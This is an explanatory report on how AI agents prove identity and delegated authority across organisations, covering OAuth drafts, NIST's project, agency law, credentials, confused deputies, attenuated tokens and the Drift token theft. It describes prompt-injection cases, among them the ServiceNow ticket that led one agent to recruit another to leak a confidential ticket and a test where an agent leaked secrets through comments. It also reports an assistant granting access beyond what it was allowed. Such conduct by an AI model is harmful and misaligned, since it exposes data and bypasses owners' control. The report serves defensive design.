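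Other work concerns requests between *trust domains*. A trust domain is a set of systems that accept the same issuer's statements about identity and permissions. The buyer's login service and the systems that trust it form one domain, and the supplier has another. The SPIFFE framework gives running programs a cryptographic identity that includes the name of their trust domain. If the two companies exchange public keys, the supplier's systems can verify that an identity came from the buyer's domain.

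*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents can use OAuth and an IETF design for identifying software across different systems. The July text uses and extends existing standards instead of inventing new protocols. An IETF working group has adopted it, which gives it more institutional support than an individual's draft. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026), an early individual draft, tries to combine identity across domains with evidence of consent and delegation over several steps.

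NIST also points to an emerging standard, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant. The buyer's login service could issue a statement identifying the manager, which the agent would present to the supplier's authorisation server. That server would decide whether to issue a token for the supplier's systems. The supplier keeps control of access, but it must already have agreed to accept logins from the buyer's service.

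*Signed web requests* need less preparation. RFC 9421 (2024) defines how to sign parts of a web request, and the IETF's Web Bot Auth group has been adapting the method for automated visitors. An agent's operator publishes a public key on its own domain, the agent signs each request with the matching private key, and the website checks the signature. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025. The signature lets a website confirm that a request came from an OpenAI agent, but it doesn't identify the user who sent the agent or show what that user allowed.

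Another option is the *decentralised identifier* (DID), which the World Wide Web Consortium made a standard in 2022. A DID leads to a document that normally contains public keys, and whoever holds the matching private key can prove control of the identifier. No central body has to issue it. In a comment to NIST, astral100 (2026) recommended DIDs for agents in open networks and cited the AT Protocol, which underlies the social network Bluesky, as a working example. A DID would let the supplier recognise an agent it had dealt with before. But anyone can create as many DIDs as they like, so a new one doesn't show that its holder works for the buyer.

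| Proposal | Which agent? | For whom? | Within what limits? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-token scheme | Yes | Yes | In a token that the user signs | Research proposal |
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | Yes, with the actor claim | Yes | In the new token's scope | Published standard |
| OIDC-A | Yes, including model and provider | Yes | Scope, purpose and other constraints | One author's proposal, not an adopted standard |
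| OAuth extension for consent during a task | Yes | Yes | What the user consents to | Expired draft |
| OAuth Actor Profile | Yes | Yes | Each deployment decides who may act for whom | Individual draft, with one version due to expire on 1 November |
| Existing standards applied to agents | Yes | Through OAuth | Through OAuth | IETF working group's draft |
| Signed web requests | Usually only the operator | No | No | Published signature standard; IETF work on its use by agents |
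| Decentralised identifiers | Whoever controls the key | Only with other credentials | Only with other credentials | Published standard |

### NIST's project

Companies have to work out which of these overlapping proposals to combine. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, has taken up this problem in a concept paper published in February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The NCCoE asks how companies should identify agents, manage their keys and connect their actions to a human authorisation, and how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action. It does not directly ask how to check that the person authorising the agent had the right to delegate.

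Booth and colleagues proposed to focus on use inside companies, which have more control over their agents and the systems those agents access. In that setting, one administrator can settle many questions of authority. The proposal left the hardest cases, external agents from untrusted sources, for a possible later phase.

The paper drew more than 600 responses by NIST's count. Spruce Systems (2026), which sells digital identity technology, argued that an agent's identity and permissions should belong to the environment in which it runs. A company could then review an agent's actions without asking for consent at each interaction. A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), responding to a separate NIST request about agent security, warned that people and agents expect detailed answers from identity systems that are still maturing. Two industry coalitions told NIST that records should distinguish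 what a person intended from what an agent did, according to Kotz in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*.

In its August post, which drew on the comments, NIST says that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates them. NIST expects this to be harder with consumers' agents. A shop has little control over a customer's agent, and may be unable to tell it from the customer if the two share a password. The FIDO Alliance, which develops passkeys, is looking at agent credentials that would be bound to a user's identity, but this work is at an early stage.

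Booth et al. (2026) followed on 27 October with ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles call for temporary, revocable access and an action record that the agent can't alter, and they separate what an agent has permission to do from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten.

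The planned demonstrations now include consumer settings as well as companies, but neither setting clearly covers two companies whose agents deal with each other. NIST intends to finish with a practice guide based on laboratory work.

The project is still at an early stage. Galluzzo (2026) called it "planned" in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a conference session on 10 November. A week later, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed its status as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now use for AI.) The centre had released a summary of the comments and was accepting more on a rolling basis.

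### What a valid token leaves unproven

If the manager's delegation token passes every check, the storage service has good evidence that the manager gave this agent permission to delete the 2025 price files, but no evidence that the manager was entitled to give it. The signature would still be valid even if the buyer's own rules or the supplier's rights in the files ruled out the deletion.

Nagabhushanaradhya's OIDC-A partly closes this gap by requiring the authorisation server to ensure that the person delegating has the authority to grant the permissions. But the server can only check this against the information it has. The buyer's server may show that the manager's account is technically able to delete files from the bucket, but it probably doesn't contain the supply contract.

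Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* illustrates that a company with the right information can do much better. In a test, someone told a company's assistant that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The assistant was supposed to file an access request, but it tried to grant the access itself.

The article proposes a narrower design and illustrates it with a hypothetical employee, Emily, who needs to view a customer's dashboard. The system first confirms that Emily is assigned to that customer and may ask for access. She then approves the exact request, and the agent receives authority to submit it once. A different dashboard would need a new approval. This works because one company keeps the staff assignments and sets the access policy. In the shared-bucket example, the buyer knows its manager's job and the supplier knows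 which price lists it still needs, but the storage service may have neither piece of information.

A valid token is also weak evidence of why an agent is making a request. The storage service can record the words "remove outdated price files", but it can't tell whether `march.csv` is outdated. Suppose that file is the supplier's evidence of an agreed price, and a hidden instruction in another document leads the agent to delete it. The request would carry the same three tokens as a legitimate deletion and target a file in the same folder. Proof of possession wouldn't help, because the authorised agent would be using its own key.

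In a reply to NIST's August post, David Forbes of Block Vector Technologies argued that systems should check each consequential action against recognised authority and refuse it if they can't establish that authority. For the supplier's files, this would mean getting the supplier's consent. The supplier could issue its own delegation token to the buyer's agent, and the service could check it the same way as the manager's. But the service would still need to know whether the person who signed the token was entitled to act for the supplier.

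## How can an outsider check that someone may act for an organisation?

Suppose Maria, who works for the supplier, emails the buyer's agent to say that it can delete the 2025 price files. Her digital signature is valid, and the supplier confirms that she works there. The agent now knows who she is and where she works, but not whether she may approve the deletion of the supplier's files. An agent token doesn't establish that either.

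Companies can act only through people, and outsiders rarely see their internal rules. Courts have therefore had to decide when a company is bound by what someone did in its name. Their rulings help show what a technical check needs to prove.

### Actual and apparent authority

Agency law covers people who act for others. In this law, the "agent" is a person such as Maria, the "principal" is the supplier she acts for, and the "third party" is the buyer. Lawyers in the United States often start from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law that many courts follow. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) define two kinds of authority that matter here.

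Maria has *actual authority* if, when she acts, she reasonably believes from the supplier's words or conduct towards her that it wants her to do so. The supplier doesn't have to list every act. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* quotes the rule that actual authority extends to acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. If Maria's boss told her to tidy the shared bucket, she could probably approve deleting duplicates, but probably not deleting the only record of an agreed price.

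The buyer can't observe any of this. Maria's boss could also withdraw her authority this morning, and the withdrawal would take effect as soon as she had notice, even if no customer knew.

*Apparent authority* exists when a third party reasonably believes that somebody has authority and can trace that belief to the words or conduct of the principal, here the supplier. According to Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025), actual authority also requires a reasonable belief, but the belief must be the agent's.

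Suppose the supplier told the buyer last year that Maria handled everything to do with the price files. It later limited her to uploading them, but didn't tell the buyer. The buyer may still be able to hold the supplier to her approval. Even if the supplier dismisses Maria, her apparent authority lasts until the buyer can no longer reasonably believe she may act for the supplier.

Apparent authority gives Maria the power to bind the supplier, but not the right to do so. If she knows she lacks permission and approves the deletion anyway, she breaches her duty to her employer. The buyer might win the resulting dispute, but winning wouldn't restore the files. An agent should therefore look for evidence of actual authority before taking an irreversible action, even when apparent authority might protect its principal in court.

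The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, so software doesn't clearly fit the definition. If the supplier's AI agent gave the approval instead of Maria, the buyer would have a stronger case with evidence of something the supplier itself had done, such as telling customers that this agent approves deletions.

### A form at a trampoline park

*Justin Gayles vs. Sky Zone Trampoline Park* (2021), decided by the New Jersey Appellate Division, shows how courts apply the test. Joan Tongol took her son's friends to a trampoline park for a birthday party. To enter, she had to complete an on-screen form that waived the right to sue and sent disputes to private arbitration. By signing, she certified that she was the parent or guardian of every child listed, or held a power of attorney to sign for them. She ticked all the boxes, although none of the other parents had given her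 a power of attorney. One of the friends, Justin Gayles, broke his leg, and his mother sued.

The park argued that Tongol had apparent authority to sign for Justin's mother, so the dispute belonged in arbitration. The court disagreed. Justin's mother had agreed that Tongol would take him to the park, and Tongol was her agent only for that purpose. But the mother had never communicated with the park, and there was no evidence that she knew about the waiver. The park had only Tongol's statement, which its staff never questioned even though she had signed for ten children with eight different surnames.

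The court contrasted this with an earlier case in which a lender cancelled a tenant's insurance policy. The tenant had let the lender arrange the policy and act on its behalf for years without any problems. The insurer could rely on the lender's authority because the tenant's own conduct had made the lender appear to have it.

The park also complained that it couldn't realistically verify every adult who arrived with children. The court suggested that the park put a form on its website for parents to sign themselves. A buyer that builds an approval page for its suppliers makes the same mistake as the park if the page asks Maria to tick a box confirming that she is authorised, because her tick is no better than Tongol's. The buyer could instead send the question to the contact named in the supply contract, whom the supplier has already chosen to speak for it.

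### When an outsider has to ask

Courts differ on how much an outsider has to check, and New York's rule is strict. New York Appellate Digest's *Defendant Corporation in This Foreclosure Action Raised a Question of Fact* (2026) describes a case in which a man signed loan documents as president of a corporation and gave the lender bylaws that named him as its only shareholder. The corporation's officers produced other documents showing that he held no office. In May 2026 an appeal court held that his authority was in dispute, because the lender had no evidence that it had done anything else to confirm it. The court repeated that anyone who deals with an agent does so at their own risk and must try to find out the actual scope of the agent's authority.

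Under English law, a third party relying on an agent's apparent authority must make reasonable inquiries only if it has reason to believe that the agent lacks authority. The Court of Appeal rejected a more general duty to inquire in *Giwa v JNFX* (2025), which Bergson (2026) discusses in *Tacking fraud*, an article on when banks must question payment instructions.

Bergson, a barrister, considers the objection that this distinction is empty. A court decides whether somebody should have been suspicious by asking whether they made the inquiries a reasonable person would have made, which sounds like a general duty to inquire. He replies that the duty arises only if the third party knows something suspicious. That limits what an outsider must do but leaves room for argument about which facts are suspicious enough.

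Maria's own claim would not create apparent authority under either approach. But courts could treat her email differently if the supplier had introduced her as its contact for price files. An English court would probably let the buyer rely on her approval unless something suggested that she lacked authority, such as a clause in the supply contract reserving these decisions for a director. A New York court might ask why the buyer hadn't found out what a "contact" was allowed to approve. Other countries have their own rules, so a company that uses one agent across borders would be safer following the strictest that applies.

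An AI agent could also make it harder to judge whether the buyer had reason to be suspicious. The agent might have read the reserved-decisions clause months ago but failed to retrieve it when Maria's email arrived. The buyer would then have a weak excuse for not knowing about the clause, because its own system contained it.

### Getting the answer from the organisation

A technical check is more useful than Maria's word only if the organisation, or somebody it has authorised, vouches for her. Company registers already record this kind of authority in a limited way. A German business can grant an employee a *Prokura*, a broad commercial power of attorney whose extent is set by law, and the commercial register lists who holds one. If the business withdraws it, an outsider who doesn't know can generally still rely on it until the register shows the withdrawal. But most employees don't appear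 in any such register. Britain's Companies House, for example, lists a company's directors but not the staff who may approve a deletion.

The *verifiable legal entity identifier* (vLEI) can cover more people. It builds on the LEI, a 20-character code that identifies an organisation in financial transactions. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees both. For Maria, the process would work roughly like this:

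1. GLEIF approves a company as a vLEI issuer and gives it a signed credential.
2. The issuer confirms that the supplier has a valid LEI, checks the identities of the people who will represent it, and issues the supplier's own credential.
3. The supplier authorises a credential that links Maria to a role. An approved issuer must issue credentials for official roles such as chief executive, but the supplier can issue credentials for other roles itself.
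4. Maria signs her approval with the key linked to her credential.
5. The buyer's agent checks her signature and follows the credentials back through the supplier and the issuer to GLEIF, checking that nobody has revoked any of them.

If every check passes, the agent has strong evidence that the supplier recognises Maria in that role. It still needs to know what the role allows, because a head of pricing might be allowed to approve deletions at one company but not at another.

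An *authorisation registry* can answer that question directly. The Trust over IP Foundation, which develops standards for digital trust, has designed a common format called the Trust Registry Query Protocol. A simplified query about Maria, with invented values, might look like this:

```
{
  "authority_id": "supplier.example",
  "entity_id": "maria-17",
  "action": "approve-deletion",
  "resource": "shared-price-files"
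}
```

The registry replies whether that authority has authorised Maria to take that action on that resource. This is close to what the buyer's agent needs, but the reply is only as accurate as the registry's records. The protocol standardises the query but doesn't ensure that the supplier updates the entry when Maria changes jobs. An agent that saves a "yes" and reuses it next week may also miss that the authorisation has since been withdrawn.

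Some countries have run registers like this for years. In Finland, a company can use Suomi.fi e-Authorizations to authorise someone to deal with participating services, which can check the register before letting that person act. These registers mainly cover standard dealings such as filing taxes, so they are unlikely to have a category for deleting price lists from a customer's storage bucket.

An *electronic power of attorney* could be more specific. It is a document in which one party authorises another to act for it, with a signature and terms that software can check. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed European business wallets, which companies could use to store verified documents, sign other documents and authorise people to represent them. The supplier could use its wallet to authorise Maria to approve deletions from one bucket until the end of the year. The buyer's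 agent would check the supplier's identity, the terms and whether the authorisation was still in force.

A separate EU law creates a digital power of attorney for company law procedures in another member state, such as registering a branch. Member states don't have to apply it until August 2028, and it wouldn't cover the price files.

| Method | Who issues it | What someone checks first | How it ends | Use in 2026 |
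|---|---|---|---|---|
| German *Prokura* | The business grants it, and a court enters it in the register | A notary certifies the application to the register | The business revokes it and has the register updated | Long established |
| vLEI role credential | An approved issuer, or the organisation for some roles | The organisation's LEI, the person's identity and the role | The issuer of the credential revokes it | Apparently mostly pilots and early deployments, far rarer than the LEI |
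| Authorisation registry | Whoever has the power to add entries | Depends on the registry's rules | The registry changes the entry | Established for some government services, with the common query format still new |
| Power of attorney in a European business wallet | The company | The company's identity, with the details depending on the final law | The company withdraws it | Planned |

All of these methods depend on somebody at the supplier having the right to grant or record Maria's authority. An IT administrator who can edit the registry can make Maria look authorised, even if the administrator has no right to decide what happens to the files. The buyer's agent would receive the same "yes" as if someone with that right had approved the entry. The supplier can reduce this risk by requiring a director to sign changes to the registry, since an outsider can usually confirm from a company register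 who the directors are.

### What a credential leaves out

The draft by Bucci and Lu for the Decentralized Identity Foundation helps explain why a role credential is incomplete. They write that an organisation's authority comes from a statute, an agreement or the terms under which it operates in a regulated field, just as a person's comes from a role or a contract. These sources determine the conditions on the authority. In Maria's case, the supply contract might give the supplier a right to keep the files, the supplier's internal rules might let only a director waive that right, and the director might have delegated that power to Maria only for duplicates.

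A credential reduces all this to a few fields. Bucci and Lu warn that if it omits an important condition, a system can follow the credential exactly and still do something that the person who granted the authority didn't intend. They also note that some expectations never appear in a formal document. Maria's director might assume she would ask before approving a deletion during a price dispute, but have no field for recording that expectation.

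Verifiable credentials, to which the vLEI's role credentials are related, suit claims about who a party is or what position it holds, but their designers didn't intend them to express permissions. Existing standards have converged on how to structure a credential, but companies still lack an agreed way to state and evaluate the permissions attached to it.

Bucci and Lu want the conditions of a delegation to stay attached to it across organisations. The receiving system should check them at the moment of action, and investigators should be able to reconstruct the full chain of delegation afterwards. These requirements are sensible, but the draft doesn't test a system that meets them. It is at version 0.1, and its abstract is still the placeholder "add text here". Bucci and Lu also deliberately don't prescribe a technology, so the buyer and supplier would have to agree on the fields and their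 meanings themselves.

### Authority on paper and in practice

Even a complete record can fail to show who really makes a decision. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) argues that companies often document one structure of authority and follow another. Employees learn to work around the difference, but an AI agent has only the records its developers connected it to.

His example is an invented consumer goods company with rules on price discounts. A country manager may approve discounts of up to 10%, and a regional director must approve anything higher. Above 25%, the finance department must agree as well. Shariff divides the company's descriptions of itself into five domains and shows how each could depart from the written rule:

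| Domain | What it contains | What could go wrong in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Formal roles and informal influence | Sales staff still take decisions to the previous director, who has moved to another job |
| Business | The meanings of the company's terms | Sales calculates a discount from the list price, and finance from the net invoice price |
| Process | Official procedures | Staff approve urgent deals by phone and log them afterwards |
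| Machine | Code, data and permissions | The software still gives approval rights to the previous director |
| Real world | The outside facts that the company has to track | The approver can't yet see what the discount does to profits |

He proposes recording six elements for each grant of authority: the actor, the action, the object, the context in which the grant applies, the justification for it, and a "DNA-Coefficient", which scores how far practice departs from the documents. A score of zero means that practice matches the documents, and a separate label gives the direction of any difference.

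To calculate the score, a company would compare its official approvals with emails and other records of who actually decided, map who communicates with whom, and ask staff whom they consult. One person each from the business, the technical team, and compliance or audit would have to confirm the result before anyone used it to set an agent's permissions.

The evidence for this method is thin. Shariff says that nobody has tested any of the measurements and that he is planning a pilot. He made up the discount example, and he says its problems are common but cites no studies of how common. His sample record contains a score of 0.52, but he gives no formula for combining the measurements, so another company couldn't reproduce it. He cites an experiment with 1,800 runs, but it tested a different framework, designed to improve how agents reason and speak, so it isn't evidence that his score can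 detect a mismatch in authority.

The basic claim is still plausible. The insurance case that the New Jersey court discussed depended partly on years of actual dealings, so the law already treats practice as relevant. The choice of exactly five domains is harder to justify, as is the use of one score for problems as different as an outdated software permission and a disagreement about the word "discount".

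Giving practice too much weight is also risky. If sales staff keep asking the previous director to approve discounts, this shows that he has influence, but not that the company wants him to decide. An agent that learned to follow him could repeat an unauthorised habit much faster than the staff did. Somebody at the company would have to decide whether to change the rule or stop the practice, instead of relying on a score.

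The buyer couldn't use this method to check Maria's authority anyway, because it has no right to search the supplier's emails or interview its staff. But it has its own record of dealing with her. If the supplier has accepted her approvals of similar deletions for years, that is some evidence that she is authorised to give them. If her director reversed her most recent approval, the buyer's agent should ask the director before deleting anything, even if Maria's credential is still valid.

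## How does authority get lost when one system acts for another?

Even if Maria had every right to approve the deletion, her authority could be lost when the request is passed on. The buyer's agent might hand the job to a clean-up program with its own access to the bucket. The storage service would check that program's permissions, so it couldn't distinguish the deletion Maria approved from one that somebody else got the program to make. A program is a *confused deputy* when a party that lacks its permissions tricks it into using them on that party's behalf.

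### A compiler and a billing file

The name comes from a story that Norm Hardy, an operating system designer, told in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). He called it "nearly true", with inessential details changed. It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. Its developers wanted it to keep a record, in a file there called STAT, of which language features people used, so they gave it a licence to write to any file in SYSX. SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL.

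Customers could also have the compiler write debugging output to a file they named. One customer learned the name of the billing file and entered it. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which let it overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX.

The compiler had permission to write to BILL but the customer didn't, so checking the compiler's permissions more carefully wouldn't have helped. Hardy writes that the compiler "serves two masters". It was supposed to use its own licence to record statistics and the customer's authority to write debugging output, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using.

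He considers several repairs to the compiler and finds a problem with each:

- It could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere.
- It could refuse any file in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to files there.
- It could refuse BILL by name, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

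Tymshare instead added a command that let a program "switch hats", or state which of its two authorities it was using. This would have protected the billing records. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and files weren't the only things that needed protection. The rules for opening a file had also grown more complicated, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

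### One customer names another's account

The same thing can happen between companies that share a cloud vendor. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* uses an invented firm, Example Corp, which monitors its customers' AWS accounts to help them cut costs. Each customer creates a *role* in its own account and gives Example Corp the role's identifier. A role is a set of permissions that Example Corp can take on.

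Suppose the buyer and one of its competitors both use Example Corp. The identifier for the buyer's role isn't secret, so the competitor learns or guesses it and gives it to Example Corp as its own. When the competitor asks for a report, Example Corp takes on the buyer's role and reads the buyer's account. AWS allows this because the buyer told it to trust Example Corp.

An *external identifier* prevents this. Example Corp assigns each customer a different number, such as 12345 for the buyer and 67890 for the competitor. The buyer sets its role to accept Example Corp only when the request includes 12345. Example Corp always sends the number of the customer it is working for, so if the competitor names the buyer's role, the request contains 67890 and AWS refuses it.

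Unlike a password, the number doesn't have to be secret. The competitor could know that the buyer's number is 12345 and still have no way to make Example Corp send it. But Example Corp has to issue the numbers itself, because if customers could choose their own, the competitor could choose 12345 too.

The external identifier resembles Tymshare's "switch hats" command, because Example Corp now declares whose authority it is using. The identifier works only if Example Corp sends the right number and the buyer's role requires it. AWS therefore advises vendors to try using each new role without the correct number, and not to save the role if the attempt succeeds. FireMon's *Advanced Techniques for Defending AWS ExternalID and Cross-Account AssumeRole Access* cites an older survey by the security firm Praetorian, in which 37% of 90 vendors had not implemented the identifier correctly.

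AWS's own services can be confused deputies too. CloudTrail, which records activity in an account, can write its logs to a bucket in another account. If the bucket's owner trusts CloudTrail without conditions, a stranger who knows the bucket's name can have CloudTrail write logs there. The owner can prevent this by specifying the account that CloudTrail must be acting for.

### A ticket that an administrator's agent read

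Agents based on language models can become confused deputies when someone asks for data that the agent can access but the person cannot. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the human resources database, but the agent does, and it answers. The obvious remedy is to make the agent use the employee's permissions instead of its own.

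ServiceNow's agents worked roughly like that, and it wasn't enough. The company sells software for managing internal requests such as IT support tickets, and its Now Assist agents can find and recruit each other. In November 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported on tests of these agents by Aaron Costello, then a researcher at the security company AppOmni. According to AppOmni, authority flowed like this:

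1. A user who could create tickets, but couldn't read other people's, put text addressed to AI agents in a ticket's description.
2. An administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket.
3. The text led that agent to seek help from a more powerful one, which could read and change records.
4. The more powerful agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the user's own ticket, where the user could read them.

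By default, the agents had the permissions of the person who started the interaction, the administrator. The administrator was entitled to read the confidential ticket, so the agents never exceeded those permissions. But the administrator had only wanted to categorise one ticket, and the agents used the administrator's permissions for something that ticket's author wanted.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter limit, under which an agent may do only what every party in its delegation chain could do. This would solve the salary problem, but it would have protected the confidential ticket only if the system had counted the ticket's author as part of the chain, even though the author had delegated nothing. Counting ticket authors would also make an administrator's agent lose most of its access whenever it read a ticket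 from a junior employee.

The whole case arose within one platform, which managed the tickets, the users' permissions and the agents. That should have made it easier to work out who had written the text and what that person was allowed to read. If the ticket had come from another company, its author's permissions would have been in a directory that the platform couldn't access.

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it updated its documentation. Costello agreed that it "isn't a bug in the AI" and blamed the default settings. He recommended requiring a person to approve powerful actions, and putting agents in separate teams so that a harmless one can't recruit a powerful one. AppOmni's account describes a test rather than an attack on a customer. The company sells a product that monitors such agents.

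Other agent software has a similar weakness. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, two popular toolkits for building agents, and of Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks whether a particular use is authorised. In a test with a simulated payment system, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain the kind of output a misled model might produce, and it changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's.

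### References that carry permission

Hardy thought the underlying mistake was separating a file's name from the permission to use it. His remedy was the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and carries the permission to use it.

In a capability system, Tymshare would have given the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and a customer who wanted debugging output would have given it a capability for the output file. The customer who overwrote the billing records would have had no capability for the billing file, BILL, to give. The compiler wouldn't have needed to check file names or know that the billing file existed.

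Hardy had feared that all these capabilities would take up most of a computer's storage, but they replaced so many other mechanisms that his systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones with access lists. He had helped build KeyKOS, one of those systems, so he wasn't a neutral judge. He also warned that adding capabilities to a system with traditional access controls sometimes combined the disadvantages of both.

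That warning applies to agents because most of the services they use already have access lists. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, June 2026), a draft for the IETF, proposes a signed token that works like a capability. It lists the tools an agent may use and the values the agent may give them, and the agent acts under the token instead of its own standing access. If the buyer's clean-up program received such a token but kept its old credential for the whole bucket, someone could still get it to use that credential.

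### Narrowing a grant three times

The holder of a capability can pass on a weaker version of it, but not a stronger one. This is called *attenuation*, and each holder in a delegation chain can do it in turn, whereas the tokens described earlier mostly cover a single hand-over.

Suppose the supplier has agreed that the buyer may delete old price lists, and the storage service accepts tokens like Niyikiza's. The buyer's authorisation server gives its purchasing agent a 30-day grant. The purchasing agent passes part of that grant to a clean-up agent, which passes a smaller part to a deletion tool run by an outside records firm.

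| Grant | Recipient | What it allows | What the recipient verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day | Purchasing agent | Read and delete any file in `shared-prices` | The server signed the grant and tied it to the purchasing agent's key |
| One-day | Clean-up agent | Delete files in `shared-prices/2025/` | The 30-day grant is valid, the purchasing agent signed the new one, and its actions, files and expiry time all fit inside the 30-day grant |
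| Ten-minute | Records firm's tool | Delete `shared-prices/2025/march.csv` | Both earlier grants are valid, the clean-up agent signed the new one, and it fits inside the one-day grant |

The clean-up agent and the records firm's tool also check that the new grant is tied to their own key. Each grant can allow only what the one above it allows, and it can't expire later. If the purchasing agent's grant has six hours left, the "one-day" grant can last six hours at most.

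When the tool asks to delete the file, the storage service repeats the checks on the whole chain, starting from the server's public key, which it already trusts. It also makes the tool prove that it holds the right private key, and checks that the ten-minute grant covers the request. It would refuse a request to read `march.csv` or to delete `april.csv`. The recipients' own checks mainly keep them from accepting a grant that the service will reject.

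The service has to compare every pair of grants. Suppose an attacker misleads the purchasing agent into writing a one-day grant for a different bucket, and the clean-up agent narrows that to a ten-minute grant for a single file. A service that compared only those two grants would find nothing wrong, because the ten-minute grant fits inside the one-day grant. The violation is that the one-day grant covers a bucket the 30-day grant does not. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026), another IETF draft, requires the service to reject the whole chain in such a case.

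Token exchange, the existing OAuth method, can also narrow a grant, but the agent must contact the authorisation server each time. With Niyikiza's method, the holder can write the narrower token and the service can verify the chain, both without contacting the server. This suits agents that take many quick steps or work across companies. The server can still limit how many times recipients may pass the authority on. With a limit of two, the records firm's tool couldn't pass the authority to anyone else.

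The drawback of narrowing the grant is that the records firm's tool can't read `march.csv`, so it can't detect that the price list is still in force. The purchasing agent can read the file, so it has to determine correctly whether the list is in force before it passes the job on.

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) tested narrowing with a monitor that checks each action outside the language model. The researchers inserted malicious instructions into 45 runs of office tasks such as summarising a contract. Two small open models proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of the runs respectively, and the monitor blocked every attempt. The monitor was almost certain to succeed, because each attack involved an action the grant clearly didn't allow.

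In a longer test, where agents talked to each other and could try again after a refusal, 38 of 45 attacked runs leaked data without the monitor and nine did with it. All nine were code reviews in which the agent put the secret in a comment that it had permission to post and outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor can prevent this if it ignores the content and amount of what an agent sends, because it cannot distinguish a leak from a harmless comment.

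Companies also don't yet have a common format for these chains. In April, *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) found no production-ready standard for tracing authority through several delegations, and no shared vocabulary for comparing scopes. If the buyer's system writes "delete" and the records firm's writes "purge", the service can't automatically check whether one scope falls within the other. Hassan's draft appeared in August, and the IETF draft *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026) proposed a different format in September.

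### Taking authority back

Suppose the supplier disputes a price, and the buyer wants to stop all deletions immediately. In the system that Tran-Truong and colleagues built, withdrawing a grant also withdraws every grant made from it, so a program that resumes after its task is cancelled can't act. This works because one monitor records every grant and checks every action.

The buyer, the storage service and the records firm share no such monitor. The service can verify the chain's signatures without contacting the buyer, but those signatures stay valid after the buyer withdraws a grant. So the buyer has to notify the service, or the service has to check a list of withdrawn grants. *Agent Delegation Chain* reuses an existing format for such lists, and the IETF draft *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) proposes withdrawing whole chains in real time. If the service misses the withdrawal,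 the ten-minute grant still expires soon, but the 30-day grant could stay usable for weeks.

In 2025, a theft of tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams, showed how hard it can be to withdraw authority when many companies are involved. Customers of Salesloft, which runs Drift, had connected Drift to their accounts on other services such as Salesforce, where companies keep customer records. Drift stored the OAuth tokens for these connections.

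An intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. Google's investigators, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, give the dates of what followed:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–18 August | The intruder uses the tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts |
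| 9 August | The intruder uses tokens for Drift's email connection to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's active tokens |
| 28 August | The investigators confirm the theft of the email tokens, and Google reports that it has revoked them |

Austin Larsen, who co-wrote the investigators' report, told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that were "potentially" affected. The report doesn't give the number of companies that lost data. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that they were affected, according to The Hacker News (2025).

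The withdrawal on 20 August came twelve days after the thefts from Salesforce began, and it didn't cover the email tokens. At first, Salesloft indicated that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. After finding that email tokens had been stolen, the investigators told all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

The intruder also searched the exported data for passwords and for keys to other services, including AWS. Revoking Drift's tokens had no effect on these credentials. No common chain linked them to Drift, so each customer had to search its own records for exposed passwords and keys and replace them.

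The intruder stole Drift's tokens and didn't need to mislead Drift, so Drift wasn't a confused deputy. Narrower, shorter-lived grants would have limited what each stolen token could do. But if Drift had stored a long-lived grant together with its signing key, the intruder could have taken both and kept making new short-lived grants.

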